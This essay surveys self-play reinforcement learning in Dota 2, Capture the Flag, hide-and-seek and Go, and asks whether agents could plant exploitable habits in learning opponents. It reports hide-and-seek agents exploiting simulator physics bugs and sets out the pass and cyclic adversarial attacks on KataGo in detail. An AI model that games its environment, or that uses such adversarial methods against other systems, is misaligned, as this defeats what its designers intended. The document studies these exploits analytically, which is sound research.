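From April 18 to 21, 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against the system in an event called Arena. Berner and colleagues count 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%, and lost 42 games to 29 different teams. In 3,140 of the wins, people had abandoned the game, sometimes before play began. Without those games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. The 4,075 wins reported in GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* exclude the abandoned games, so they correspond to 99.0% rather than the 99.4% in the headline.

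Humans took 459 games to beat OpenAI Five for the first time, but one team later won ten games in a row. A team with an even chance of winning each game would have about a one in a thousand chance of doing that, so this team's method almost certainly gave it an advantage.

ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how players beat OpenAI Five. They attacked along different lanes and avoided group fights. They also killed enemy creeps before the creeps could reach the players' base, because Dota 2 makes buildings much harder to damage when attackers arrive without creeps. They used invisibility to escape ambushes and attack buildings, and bought items that did extra damage to buildings. OpenAI Five was slow to defend its Ancient, so the players could destroy the Ancient quickly once it was exposed.

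OpenAI Five relied heavily on group battles, and so did the copies it practised against. An opponent that refused to fight as a group and attacked everywhere at once would have been unusual in its training. OpenAI had noticed that its heroes preferred to stay together in a single lane, and had begun penalising them for leaving randomly assigned lanes. A later test showed little benefit from the penalty. Invisibility was also added late, since OpenAI had barred it from the June 2018 matches. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, thought the network could learn to handle invisibility, but called the scripted components a clear weakness that training would not change.

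No source describes a training opponent that won by spreading out or using invisibility in this way. If one had regularly done so, the same network would also have been playing the losing side, and training would have rewarded a defence. Arena players cannot have introduced the weaknesses, because OpenAI Five did not train on human games.

### Tests of robustness

Arena is the paper's main test of whether people could reliably exploit the system. Thousands of teams played, but they had only four days to develop and share strategies. The system's low overall loss rate is also weak evidence of how it would do against an opponent who knows how to exploit it. GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games, though selecting teams by their wins inflates this figure.

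The final OpenAI Five still had much room for improvement. Rerun, which started from random parameters and trained for two months in the final version of the game, beat it in more than 98% of games and took about a fifth of the computing power to train. OpenAI had stopped training OpenAI Five before Rerun began, so Rerun cannot have caused any weaknesses it exploited. Berner and colleagues attribute the gap to the original network settling at a lower level of skill after so much surgery. They do not distinguish how much of Rerun's advantage came from general strength and how much from particular exploits.

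At least one fault seems to have come from the learning process alone. While looking into a failed surgery, a member of the team found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unaltered version. The detailed rewards barely changed, so Berner and colleagues think training could not detect the improvement.

OpenAI did not train an exploiter against a frozen OpenAI Five, whereas AlphaStar's main exploiters trained against its main agents. It also did not report the network's lowest win rate against its past versions, which would have measured forgetting. It never compared training with and without past versions, so it is unknown how much the 20% of games against them helped prevent strategy collapse. Its controlled experiments mostly covered the first week or so of training at a smaller scale, because repeating the full run with different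 settings would have cost too much.

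## Capture the Flag: a population of agents under evolutionary selection

DeepMind's Capture the Flag system used the copying step of population-based training (PBT) on 30 agents training in parallel. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five both trained without that step, so neither could choose which agents to copy based on whether their earlier play had led to better results later.

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) studied capture the flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena, a first-person shooting game. Two teams each have a base and a flag. To score, a player touches the other team's flag, carries it home and touches their own flag, which must be in its place. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag they are carrying and returns to base. The team with more captures after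 five minutes wins. In training, each team had two agents, and each agent saw only its own view of the game and its own points.

### A reward learned for each agent

DeepMind first tried a self-play agent that learned nothing from a single reward for the result of each game. The final For The Win (FTW) agents instead received rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag, being tagged, or seeing a teammate score. Each agent had its own weights for these events. The weights started at random sizes between 0.1 and 10, positive for helpful events and negative for harmful ones, and population-based training (PBT) then adjusted them.

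Training therefore worked on two levels. Reinforcement learning changed an agent's parameters to raise its own weighted total of events. PBT changed the weights on those events, along with settings such as the learning rate, to raise the agent's chance of winning.

The first level discounted future rewards steeply, and only PBT used match results. Agents acted 15 times per second with a discount factor of 0.99 per action, so a reward arriving 4.6 seconds later counted half as much as an immediate one, and one arriving a minute later counted about 1/8,500 as much.

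### How PBT chose which agents to copy

Each agent played about 450,000 training games and had an Elo rating based on the results. Jaderberg and colleagues treated a team's rating as the sum of its members' ratings. At intervals, PBT compared an agent with another picked at random, using their ratings to estimate how often two copies of one would beat two copies of the other. It could then replace the weaker agent's parameters, reward weights and settings with the stronger one's. PBT changed inherited values by 20% up or down, with a probability of 5%, and then let the new copy learn for 1,000 games before altering it again. PBT could therefore alter an agent at most about 450 times.

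The paper's wording leaves the threshold for copying unclear. It says copying happened if an agent's estimated chance of winning was "less than 70%", which, taken literally, would include two agents of equal strength. The intended rule may have required the stronger agent to win at least 70% of the time, which takes a lead of 74 rating points. IEEE Spectrum describes a different rule, under which an agent copied another if its chance of winning was less than 70% as high as the other's, meaning a chance below 41%, or a deficit of 31 points. A small advantage gained by weakening a rival might therefore trigger copying under one rule but not another.

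### What makes this the case to examine most closely

PBT selected agents on their results over many games, so it could copy an agent for wins that came from exploiting a bad habit the agent had earlier caused in its rivals. Krueger and colleagues found that PBT can reveal hidden incentives, which makes this possibility more than theoretical.

The rivals were also learning, because every player in a training game sent its experience to its own learner. Whatever one agent did therefore became training data for the other three. Unlike an AlphaStar exploiter, an FTW agent influenced its rivals directly, and it kept its parameters afterwards unless PBT overwrote them.

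The internal rewards removed another obstacle, because losing a game did not directly lower an FTW agent's reward. If an agent's reward weights made tagging more valuable than capturing flags, it could keep chasing opponents even when this made it lose games. If its rivals responded by learning to stay near their own base, the agent would face fewer attackers, and it might find captures easier and begin to collect them. Ordinary learning could produce that switch without assigning credit across games, and PBT would select only on the eventual improvement in results.

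This story is invented, and each step would have to work in practice. Weights on 13 events would also have to be able to produce the habit, and the habit would have to survive PBT while the agent was losing.

### How much one agent could gain

Several features of the system worked against such an investment. The following estimate, which does not come from Jaderberg and colleagues, applies the published settings to an invented case.

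Suppose all 30 agents are equally skilled. Each game groups an agent with three of the other 29 and randomly splits the four into two teams of two. Agent A therefore appears in about 10% of agent B's games, as an opponent in 7% and as a teammate in 3%. Training in the other 90% can undo what B learns from playing with or against A.

Matchmaking by skill can raise these shares. The system first picked one agent at random, then chose the others with weights proportional to

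e^(−18(p − 0.5)²),

where p is the first agent's estimated chance of beating the candidate. An evenly matched candidate has a weight of 1, one that the first agent beats 70% of the time has a weight of 0.49, and one that it beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.06. If only nine other agents were close to B in skill and B played only with them, A would be its opponent in 22% of games. The rest of the estimate uses 7%.

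Now suppose A has given B a habit that only A can exploit, which raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 65% when they are opponents. They are opponents in 7% of A's games, so A's overall win rate rises by about one percentage point, which adds about 7 points to its rating. PBT's estimate of the chance that two copies of A beat two copies of an unaffected agent would then be 52%. A's lead is well below the 74 points needed under one reading of the copying rule and the 31 needed under another.

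If any rating lead were enough for one agent to be selected over another, chance would often decide the outcome. Over 1,000 games, the difference between the measured ratings of two equally strong agents has a standard deviation of about 15 points. An agent that was truly 7 points stronger would be rated higher in roughly two comparisons out of three.

This ignores what A sacrifices to instil the habit. The agents' input did not identify their opponents, so A would have to recognise B by its play or make the sacrifice in every game. Suppose A's win rate falls from 50% to 40% for 1,000 games while it instils the habit. A loses 100 wins, and if the habit then raises its win rate by one percentage point, it needs nearly 10,000 further games to recover them. By then B will have faced A in more than 600 games, and because the habit makes B lose more often, B will have a strong incentive to drop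 it.

PBT might also remove A before A benefited from its sacrifice. If A wins 40% of its games, its rating falls by about 70 points, and the estimated chance that a team of two A's wins drops to 31%. This is lower than A's own win rate because the comparison fills a whole team with copies of A. At 31%, A would copy a stronger rival under the rule that IEEE Spectrum describes, and would only just avoid doing so under a 30% cutoff. The sacrifice could fit within the 1,000 games of protection after copying, but A's rating would still reflect its losses when the protection ended.

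#### Weaknesses that everyone can exploit

A habit that every agent can exploit would help A even less, because the other 28 agents would gain as much from it without giving anything up for it. It would also hurt A whenever B was its teammate, which happens half as often as B is its opponent.

Such a weakness would not last long either. If it reduced B's win rate to 35% in all its games, a team of two B's would have an estimated 22% chance of winning. That is low enough for B to copy a stronger agent's parameters under any reading of the rule, and B would lose the habit when it did. A planted weakness is therefore more likely to survive if it is small or if few agents can exploit it, but both conditions limit what A can gain.

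#### Copies on both sides

If PBT copies A anyway, the copy inherits A's ability to exploit B, so A has no advantage over the copy, just as neither side had an advantage when OpenAI Five played itself. If A's descendants took over the whole population, no rival with the planted habit would remain.

If A's descendants made up half the population partway through that process, a remaining rival would face at least one of them in 78% of its games instead of 7%, so they could have far more influence on what it learned. If all the remaining rivals had the habit, each descendant would also meet opponents it could exploit in 78% of its games, and the estimated benefit could approach the full 15 percentage points.

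So cultivation would have been much easier for a line of agents that had already spread for some other reason, such as better navigation. Its members would still have had to keep the same unusual play while each kept learning separately, and by the time they had the most influence, they would already have been winning the competition. The incentive could therefore have been present in this system, and PBT could in principle have revealed it. The estimate suggests that selection would seldom have detected the gain for a single agent starting alone.

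### Behaviours that rose and fell

Some behaviours in the published measurements changed a great deal during training. Jaderberg and colleagues recorded 1,000 games for each agent they analysed, cut them into two-second clips, and described every moment of play with 56 yes-or-no features, such as whether a teammate was visible or who held each flag. A neural network compressed the clips, and a clustering method sorted them into 32 types of behaviour. The researchers recognised many of these as tactics that people use.

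They followed three of them through training:

- Camping in the opponents' base, where an agent waits for the flag to reappear, developed early.
- Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared.
- Defending the home base became more common again towards the end.

The agent's internal rewards changed over the same period. At first it put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. That weight later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. Jaderberg and colleagues link the larger penalty to the return of home defence.

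The recorded games pitted the agents against scripted bots of medium skill, which did not learn, so the changes in the curves must come from changes in the agent itself. The agents' real training partners were absent, so the curves contain no information about how rivals responded. They therefore cannot support or refute the idea that agents influenced their rivals during this sequence, for example by camping in enemy bases until the rivals learned to stay at home, then taking advantage of the missing attackers.

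There are more ordinary explanations. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Capture the Flag*, a DeepMind post accompanying the study's publication in Science, suggest that agents followed teammates less as they learned to divide the work. Yin and colleagues also class Capture the Flag as a non-transitive game, so some tactics would come and go simply because agents found counters to them.

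The study's other analyses were also limited to single games. To find out what information an agent's network represented, the researchers tried to predict 40 facts about the game from the network's internal activity, each at five points in time up to 20 frames before or after the present. These facts included whether the agent held the flag and whether it would soon be in the opponents' base, but not what a rival was learning from one game to the next.

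No published analysis of these agents linked one agent's behaviour to another's later weakness. The 2019 post shows the ratings of all 30 agents and a family tree of which agents copied which, but the tree shows only that a line spread, not why. The lack of reported cultivation therefore means that nobody tested for it. A brief attempt, say 1,000 games, would probably not have shown up in the ratings either, since that is about 0.2% of an agent's training.

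There is some evidence that the agents' strength did not depend mainly on their rivals' habits. Jaderberg and colleagues had pairs of agents collect flags on unfamiliar maps with no opponents. FTW agents averaged 37 flags per match, compared with 9 for self-play agents trained on Quake's standard points. A version trained only on this task scored 44. FTW agents had thus learned to navigate and work together almost as well as agents that practised nothing else. The test provides little evidence about their tactics against opponents, but having weakened a rival in training could not have raised their scores.

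### The tournament and the game testers

The FTW agents also outperformed people in a tournament with 40 human players who had experience of first-person games. The maps were new to both the people and the agents. The people could not talk to one another and did not know which players were human. A pair of agents captured 16 more flags per game on average than a pair of humans. Teams of one human and one agent beat a pair of agents in 5% of games.

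Fast reactions and accurate tagging explained part of this. FTW agents hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for humans, and tried to tag a newly visible opponent after about 0.26 seconds, less than half the time humans took. When DeepMind trained new agents that saw the game 0.267 seconds late, strong human players still won only 21% of their games against them.

Each person in the tournament played only seven games with or against the agents and other people, which left little time to find a weakness. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore asked two professional game testers to play as a team against a fixed pair of FTW agents, talking freely and experimenting. They ran the test under two conditions, so accounts of it can give different practice times and opposite impressions of how it ended.

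In the first, every game used the same complex map, which the agents had not seen in training. After six hours the testers were winning consistently. They had played exploratory games to learn which routes the agents preferred, mapped those routes, and then coordinated their attacks to avoid them.

In the second, the map changed every game, as it had in the agents' training. The testers won 25% of games and drew 6.3%, even after twelve hours of practice. IEEE Spectrum describes the twelve hours as a total, so they may include the six on the fixed map. Jaderberg and colleagues report that the testers won 30% of games in a later test against the agents with delayed reactions.

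The agents were not learning during the tests on either kind of map, so the testers were exploiting existing habits. Those habits were useful to an opponent mainly when the map stayed the same. In training on indoor maps, the system generated a new layout for every game, so a rival agent had almost no chance to learn another's routes through a layout and exploit them later. An agent could therefore keep predictable routes without often losing because of them, and this weakness could last until the tests without any rival preserving it.

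## Hide-and-seek: strategies and counter-strategies in six stages

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, one team learned to rely on a tool, and the other team then took it away. This description makes it sound like opponent cultivation, and few other published self-play results are as easy to interpret that way.

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, describe a game in a simulated physical world where one to three hiders try to stay out of sight of one to three seekers. The play area has three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and walls and rooms whose layout changes from game to game. Agents can grab objects, move them and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

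A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the room. Nobody scores during this preparation phase. On every later step, the hiders receive +1 if all of them are hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. Agents also lose points for straying too far from the play area. They are not directly rewarded for touching a box or a ramp.

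### Who learned from whom

In the main runs, all the agents shared one set of policy parameters, but each acted on its own observations and memory. Training used PPO, with a 5% chance of drawing a policy at random from past versions. The seekers therefore learned almost entirely from games against the current hiders, and any habit the hiders picked up soon appeared in most of the seekers' training data. In Capture the Flag, each of the thirty agents supplied only a small part of a rival's training data.

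The hiders therefore had a lot of influence over what the seekers learned, but training did not reward them for using it. As with OpenAI Five, when a single network plays both sides, its average reward against itself is zero whatever one side does to the other (leaving aside the penalty for straying). Baker and colleagues also trained agents with separate parameters, which went through the same six stages but needed more games. These agents could have had an incentive to shape an opponent's learning, because each kept its parameters and continued to meet the same learners. But credit for an action stopped at the end of each game, so in Krueger and colleagues' terms the learning algorithm hid any such incentive.

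### The six stages

Baker and colleagues call the process an autocurriculum, a series of challenges that competing agents create for each other. An episode is one game, and the episode counts below are approximate.

| Stage | First appeared | What the agents did | What made it pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Early in training | Seekers chased hiders, who ran away | The reward for seeing or staying hidden |
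| Shelter building | 25 million episodes | Hiders pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them | Seekers had become good at finding hiders in the open |
| Ramp use | 100 million | Seekers moved ramps to the shelters and jumped in | Locked shelters blocked the seekers' view |
| Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders took the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them | Seekers were getting over the walls |
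| Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the shelter | They could no longer bring a ramp to the shelter |
| Surf defence | After box surfing | Hiders locked every box before building | Any loose box could carry a seeker |

Surfing works because agents move by applying a force to themselves, even when they are off the ground. An agent that grabs the box beneath its feet takes the box with it. The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last stage.

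Changes of stage were not always visible in the reward, so the researchers also tracked how far agents moved the boxes and ramps, and how many objects were locked at the end of the preparation phase and at the end of the game. For instance, a rise in the number of boxes locked during preparation marks the hiders' defence against box surfing.

### Were the ramps bait?

On the cultivation reading, the hiders left the ramps unlocked until the seekers had come to rely on them, and then locked them away. By then, the seekers would have lost any other ways they had of finding hiders.

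This requires a sacrifice, but for most of the period the hiders gave up nothing by leaving ramps unlocked. The seekers could not use ramps until about 100 million episodes, and locking one would have taken preparation time that the hiders needed for the shelter.

Over the next 10 million episodes, the seekers were getting in, and the hiders had long known how to lock boxes. The hiders would have been making a sacrifice if they could also have locked the ramps but chose not to because of how that would affect the seekers later, but if they had not yet learned that defence, they were just losing.

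A later gain would also have to exceed the losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hiders average 60 points a game against seekers who can't use ramps and −20 against seekers who can. Over ten million games without a defence, the hiders then lose 800 million points. If locking the ramps only brings their average back to 60, they never recover those points. To do so, they would need the seekers to play worse than before, perhaps by wasting time running to locked ramps. If this raised the hiders' average to 65, they would recover the loss after 160 million games. Box surfing arrived about 270 million games after the ramp defence, so such a scheme, if there had been one, would have had time to succeed.

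The record would therefore have to contain two comparisons. The first would compare the hiders' scores, with the ramps locked, against seekers that had come to rely on ramps and against equally practised seekers that never had. The second would compare how long hiders take to discover ramp locking against a frozen copy of the ramp-using seekers and against seekers that are still learning. The time against the frozen copy gives a benchmark for a plain best response. A much longer delay against the learning seekers would need explaining, but it wouldn't prove cultivation, since an opponent that keeps changing can also be harder to learn against.

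The published curves plot rewards and the movement and locking of objects, averaged over training runs. They don't include results for seekers kept away from ramps or for hiders trained against a frozen seeker. A fall in the hiders' reward followed by a recovery fits both explanations.

The episode counts slightly favour the ordinary explanation. The seekers needed 75 million episodes to counter shelters, while the hiders needed only about 10 million to counter ramps, which is faster than expected if they were holding back. The contrast disappears in a simpler version of the game, where hiders block the doors of a room with boxes and seekers use a ramp to get over the wall. *OpenAI: Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Interaction* (Ortega and Rodríguez, 2019), a student report on the experiment, says that in this version door blocking began at 2.69 million episodes, ramp use at 8.62 million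 and ramp defence at 14.5 million, so each counter-strategy took just under 6 million episodes. Without the frozen benchmark, nobody can say whether either delay was longer than it should have been.

Judging only by the results, one could also say that the seekers lured the hiders into locking ramps where the seekers could use them, which is a reason to distrust this kind of story. The seekers lost access to movable ramps for some 270 million episodes, then began winning by surfing on boxes, using the ramps exactly where the hiders had locked them. A long search explains the delay without any plan, because surfing earns nothing until an agent has brought a box to a ramp, climbed onto the box, grabbed it and pushed itself along.

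### Changing the room and changing the opponent

The agents clearly did learn to prepare the room for later in the same game. A hider that locks a ramp on the first step gets no reward for it until step 97 at the earliest. Training discounted rewards by a factor of 0.998 per step, so the first reward still counts for about 82% of its full value, and ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen the habit of locking ramps early.

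The benefit of locking objects lasts only for the current game, because the next one starts with the objects unlocked and in new positions. Only the agents' parameters carry over. A locked ramp would also obstruct a seeker with frozen parameters just as well as one that was still learning, whereas cultivation works only on an opponent that learns.

The hiders' play did affect what the seekers learned. The hiders' shelters gave the seekers a reason to use ramps, and locking the ramps gave them a reason to discover surfing. If this was influence over an opponent's learning, it hurt the hiders' own results, because both times it led the seekers to overcome a weakness.

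Some of the agents' other discoveries were faults in the simulator. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in machine learning, recount how hiders learned to run away forever, and how agents found further bugs after the researchers had patched that one. Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists several of the tricks:

- Without a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases took a box and ran with it endlessly.
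- Hiders abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area altogether.
- Seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upwards.

The second trick is a cruder form of tool removal. It isn't cultivation either, because the ramp is back in the next game and the hiders benefit at once. More generally, a physics engine does not learn from the games it runs. Its faults existed before any agent found them, and finding one helped the agent immediately, so this is exploitation of the environment. The researchers did patch the simulator, but an agent's reward ended with the game, so training could not teach it to hide a bug from them in order to keep using it.

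*AgentGarten* (2026) revisits hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker, both controlled by foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data). They receive skills accumulated in previous rounds and work out which apply to the current scene, whereas the 2019 agents started from random parameters and had to learn even how objects move. Because these agents carry over lessons from earlier games, one could in principle mislead the other even if neither model's parameters changed, as with the poker agents that remembered previous hands. A test for this would check whether an agent ever accepts a worse result in one round so that its opponent learns a bad lesson.

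### How much the sequence depended on scale and variety

Agents took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach ramp defence with the standard settings. These included a batch size of 64,000 chunks, each ten consecutive steps long. Larger batches greatly reduced training time but made little difference to the number of episodes needed, as long as the batch size was at least 32,000. OpenAI found that agents trained with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 never reached ramp defence in the episodes allowed.

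Ramp defence helps the hiders within a single game, but agents trained on small batches did not learn it. A sacrifice that helped only millions of games later would have been far harder to learn, even if the training procedure had assigned credit across games.

When Baker and colleagues randomised the environment less, fewer stages appeared, and agents sometimes settled on simpler strategies, such as hiders running away with boxes as movable shields. Small design changes, such as giving each agent its own locks instead of team locks or changing the minimum number of elongated boxes, could greatly increase the experience agents needed. The stages therefore depended heavily on what the environment made possible and how easily agents could discover it by chance. In a less varied environment, a team may stop short of the next counter-strategy because it has run out of situations to learn from,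 even if it looks as though an opponent has trapped it in a bad habit.

The main result does not seem to depend on OpenAI's software. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) reproduced it in *SRL* with their own training system, up to five times as fast. The replication isn't fully independent, since Yi Wu worked on both projects. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) also reports four stages in a small version with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. Neither replication was designed to test whether one team had shaped the other's learning.

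### Tests outside the game

As with OpenAI Five, reward is a poor guide to progress in hide-and-seek, because scores can stay level whether both teams are improving or both have stopped. Ratings against past versions can distinguish these cases. However, as OpenAI points out, they don't show whether an agent has learned something new or become better at something it could already do.

Baker and colleagues therefore proposed transfer tests, in which agents trained on hide-and-seek receive further training on other tasks. There were five:

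- counting objects as they move left or right out of view
- locking a box and returning to the starting point
- locking boxes in an order that the agent has to discover
- moving boxes to marked positions
- building a shelter around a cylinder

They compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents trained from scratch and with agents pretrained by count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely visited. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on many of the tasks, but slightly worse than the exploration agents at counting objects.

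These tests measure skills without an opponent present. They could show that a seeker had become better at handling boxes while its reward stayed flat. They would probably not detect a habit of running to ramps that are no longer useful, because that habit would not lower the seeker's score on any of the tasks.

The modest results bear on the idea of dependence. Hiders could place boxes precisely when building a shelter in their own game, but they could not readily use that skill elsewhere with little extra training. OpenAI suspects that the agents' representations of their skills were entangled and therefore hard to adapt. A seeker that flounders once its ramps are gone could have the same problem. It may have learned to enter shelters only by using ramps, without any hider acting to keep its skills that narrow.

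## Go: adversaries trained against a fixed KataGo

In hide-and-seek both teams kept learning, so either could in principle have caused the other's habits. In the best-known attacks on a Go program, the copies under attack had stopped learning before the attackers started, so the attackers couldn't have caused those copies' habits.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19×19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last of them. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores the points that their stones occupy or surround.

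### How KataGo learns

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. Its creator, David Wu, described its training in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). For any board, KataGo's neural network produces a policy, which gives each possible move a probability, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. KataGo then searches a tree of possible continuations. Each pass through the tree, called a playout, starts from the current board and repeatedly picks the move c with the highest score

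V(c) + 1.1 · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c)),

until it reaches a new position and adds it to the tree. V(c) is the average value found so far after move c, P(c) is the move's probability under the policy, N(c) is the number of playouts that have already tried it, and N is the total for all moves from that position. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the policy rates highly but the search has rarely tried.

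KataGo plays both sides of its training games this way. Training adjusts the policy towards the moves that received the most playouts, and the value towards the actual result. The network also learns to predict who will own each point at the end of the game. To help it discover unexpected moves, KataGo mixes 25% random noise into the policy for the move it is about to choose. In the 2019 training run, a new version of the network had to win at least 100 of 200 test games against the current version to replace it.

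### Training the adversaries

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against frozen copies of KataGo. Their main target was the strongest network at the time, which they call Latest. It had been trained on about 57 million games. They estimate that Latest plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human when it searches more than 128 positions ("visits") per move.

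The adversaries were trained in much the same way as KataGo, but they played against the victim and learned only from their own moves. When their search reached the victim's turn, it sampled a move from the victim's policy instead of assuming that the victim would play as the adversary would. The adversaries could run the victim's network on any board but had no access to its parameters. Their own networks started from random parameters and were smaller, with 6 blocks of layers compared with 40 in Latest.

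An adversary starting from random play would lose almost every game to Latest and learn little, so Wang and colleagues used a curriculum. The first adversary faced six KataGo checkpoints in order of strength, none using search, and moved to the next when it won more than half its games. The second started with a much earlier checkpoint, worked through eleven to reach Latest, and then faced Latest as its search budget rose from 2 visits per move to 131,072.

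The opponents therefore changed during training, but they were existing KataGo checkpoints, and the adversary's results affected only when it met the next one. The adversary could have kept an easy opponent for longer by losing on purpose, but its training rewarded winning the current game.

### Two attacks

| | Pass attack | Cyclic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, compared with Latest's | 0.13% | About 14% |
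| Training games | About 92,000 | About 1 million |
| Wins against Latest without search | 99.9% | 100% |
| Wins against Latest with 4,096 visits | Fails from 32 visits | 95.7% with the pass defence, 97.3% without |
| Wins against Latest with 10 million visits | Fails from 32 visits | 72% |

In the pass attack, the adversary takes one corner of the board and scatters stones through the territory that KataGo seems to control. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99.5% and passes. The adversary also passes, ending the game. The scoring rules give KataGo no points for areas that still contain enemy stones, so it loses, by an average of 86 points in one sample of games.

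The network's estimate was wrong under the rules it was using, so the attack is more than a dispute about rules. Wang and colleagues configured KataGo for computer scoring, which it had also encountered often in training, and turned off the options that make it play by human conventions. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were lost and remove them, and KataGo would win.

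They then added a defence that stops KataGo from passing until passing can no longer change the result. The pass adversary lost every game against the defended program. Training a new adversary against that program produced the cyclic attack, which doesn't depend on passing and also works when the defence is off. KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games to the cyclic adversary when using 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

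Both adversaries are poor Go players. Tony Wang, a novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the pass adversary by more than 250. The cyclic adversary also played over 2,300 games in a month on a public Go server and earned a novice's rank, though its search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than a human's, which may have handicapped it slightly. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. Czarnecki and colleagues argued that such cycles become rarer among the strongest players, but KataGo, which is near the top, still lost to an opponent near the bottom.

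### A cyclic game, move by move

In a cyclic game, KataGo's stones form a closed ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, and the adversary surrounds that ring with a second one.

In one game that an expert on the team analysed, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. By move 10, its estimated chance of winning was over 90%. At move 20, White began building a small square group that by normal standards could not avoid capture. Elsewhere, White played close to the edges and let Black dominate the centre.

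At move 74, White began using the apparently lost stones. Over more than 100 moves, it drew Black into forming a closed chain around them, while other white stones surrounded the chain from outside. Black could have saved the chain with simple moves that a person who had played for a few months might have found. White's move 189 made escape impossible, though play continued for another 109 moves.

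KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of these games, then collapses, often just one move before the capture. More search helps but doesn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits to find a winning move in each of five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

The adversary sacrifices much of the board to set its trap. As with the bait used by OpenAI's one-on-one Dota bot, the benefit comes in the same game, so ordinary reinforcement learning can reward the sacrifice. KataGo's stones end up badly placed, but its parameters don't change.

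### A weakness older than the adversary

The attack does not meet the first condition for cultivation because the victim was frozen. The adversary therefore had no incentive to influence the victim's learning, whereas for AlphaStar's main exploiters that incentive existed but was hidden.

Other self-play Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both running with enough search to be superhuman. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search kept predicting KataGo's replies rather than its actual opponent's. Its win rates therefore measure how well its own play transfers, and probably understate how far the programs share the weakness.

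Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, could adapt the method to each opponent. After studying the adversary's games, he used it without a computer's help. FAR AI's *Human games*, a page from the research organisation where several of the team worked, lists his results:

- He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each was searching 100,000 visits per move.
- He won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.
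- He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the Go server KGS. In the other game he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.
- He also beat that bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a top human would almost never lose.

Pelrine said the method was "not completely trivial" but "not super-difficult" to learn, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. Other players have since used it against several more programs.

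There is also direct evidence that the weakness predated the adversary. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum discussion started by RobertJasiek in 2023, Wu recalled testing ring-shaped groups in about 2020 or 2021, before Wang and colleagues published their first attack in 2022. He said that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo misjudged the groups, and he thought MiniGo did too. Wang and colleagues did not know about this when they trained the cyclic adversary, which found the weakness through its own games.

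These programs are not entirely independent, since Leela Zero used some training data from ELF OpenGo's networks, but KataGo learned only from its own games. The weakness is more likely to have a cause the programs share than to have been planted by an opponent in one of them, which would not explain why separately trained programs have it too.

### Where the blind spot came from

Wu's explanation starts from the programs' use of convolutional networks, which process the board in layers. Each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points, so information about liberties travels along a group one step at a time. In a ring-shaped group, it can travel all the way round and return to where it started. Wu suspects that the network does not detect this repetition, so it counts the same liberties again and rates the group as very safe.

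He had tested this by editing positions and watching KataGo's prediction of who would own each point. The large errors appeared when he added a connection that closed the ring, but not when he surrounded a group without closing one. He called the explanation likely but "not proven".

Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on pairs of nearly identical boards, in which changing a stone or two broke the ring without affecting who was winning or which groups could survive. The activity differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26, while earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. This shows that the network responds to rings in those channels, which is consistent with it counting liberties twice but doesn't establish that it does.

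A later experiment suggests that convolutional networks are not the only cause of the vulnerability. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a program trained in the same style but with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. FAR AI estimates that the program falls just short of superhuman strength at 32,768 visits. It was still vulnerable to the original cyclic attack. Both types of network may make a similar mistake about rings, or the main cause may be the games they learned from.

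Rings are very uncommon in self-play games. The two explanations are compatible, since the network may naturally tend to misjudge rings and self-play may include too few examples to correct this. After Wu added some ring positions to KataGo's training, it resisted the original adversary much better, though a retrained adversary could beat it again.
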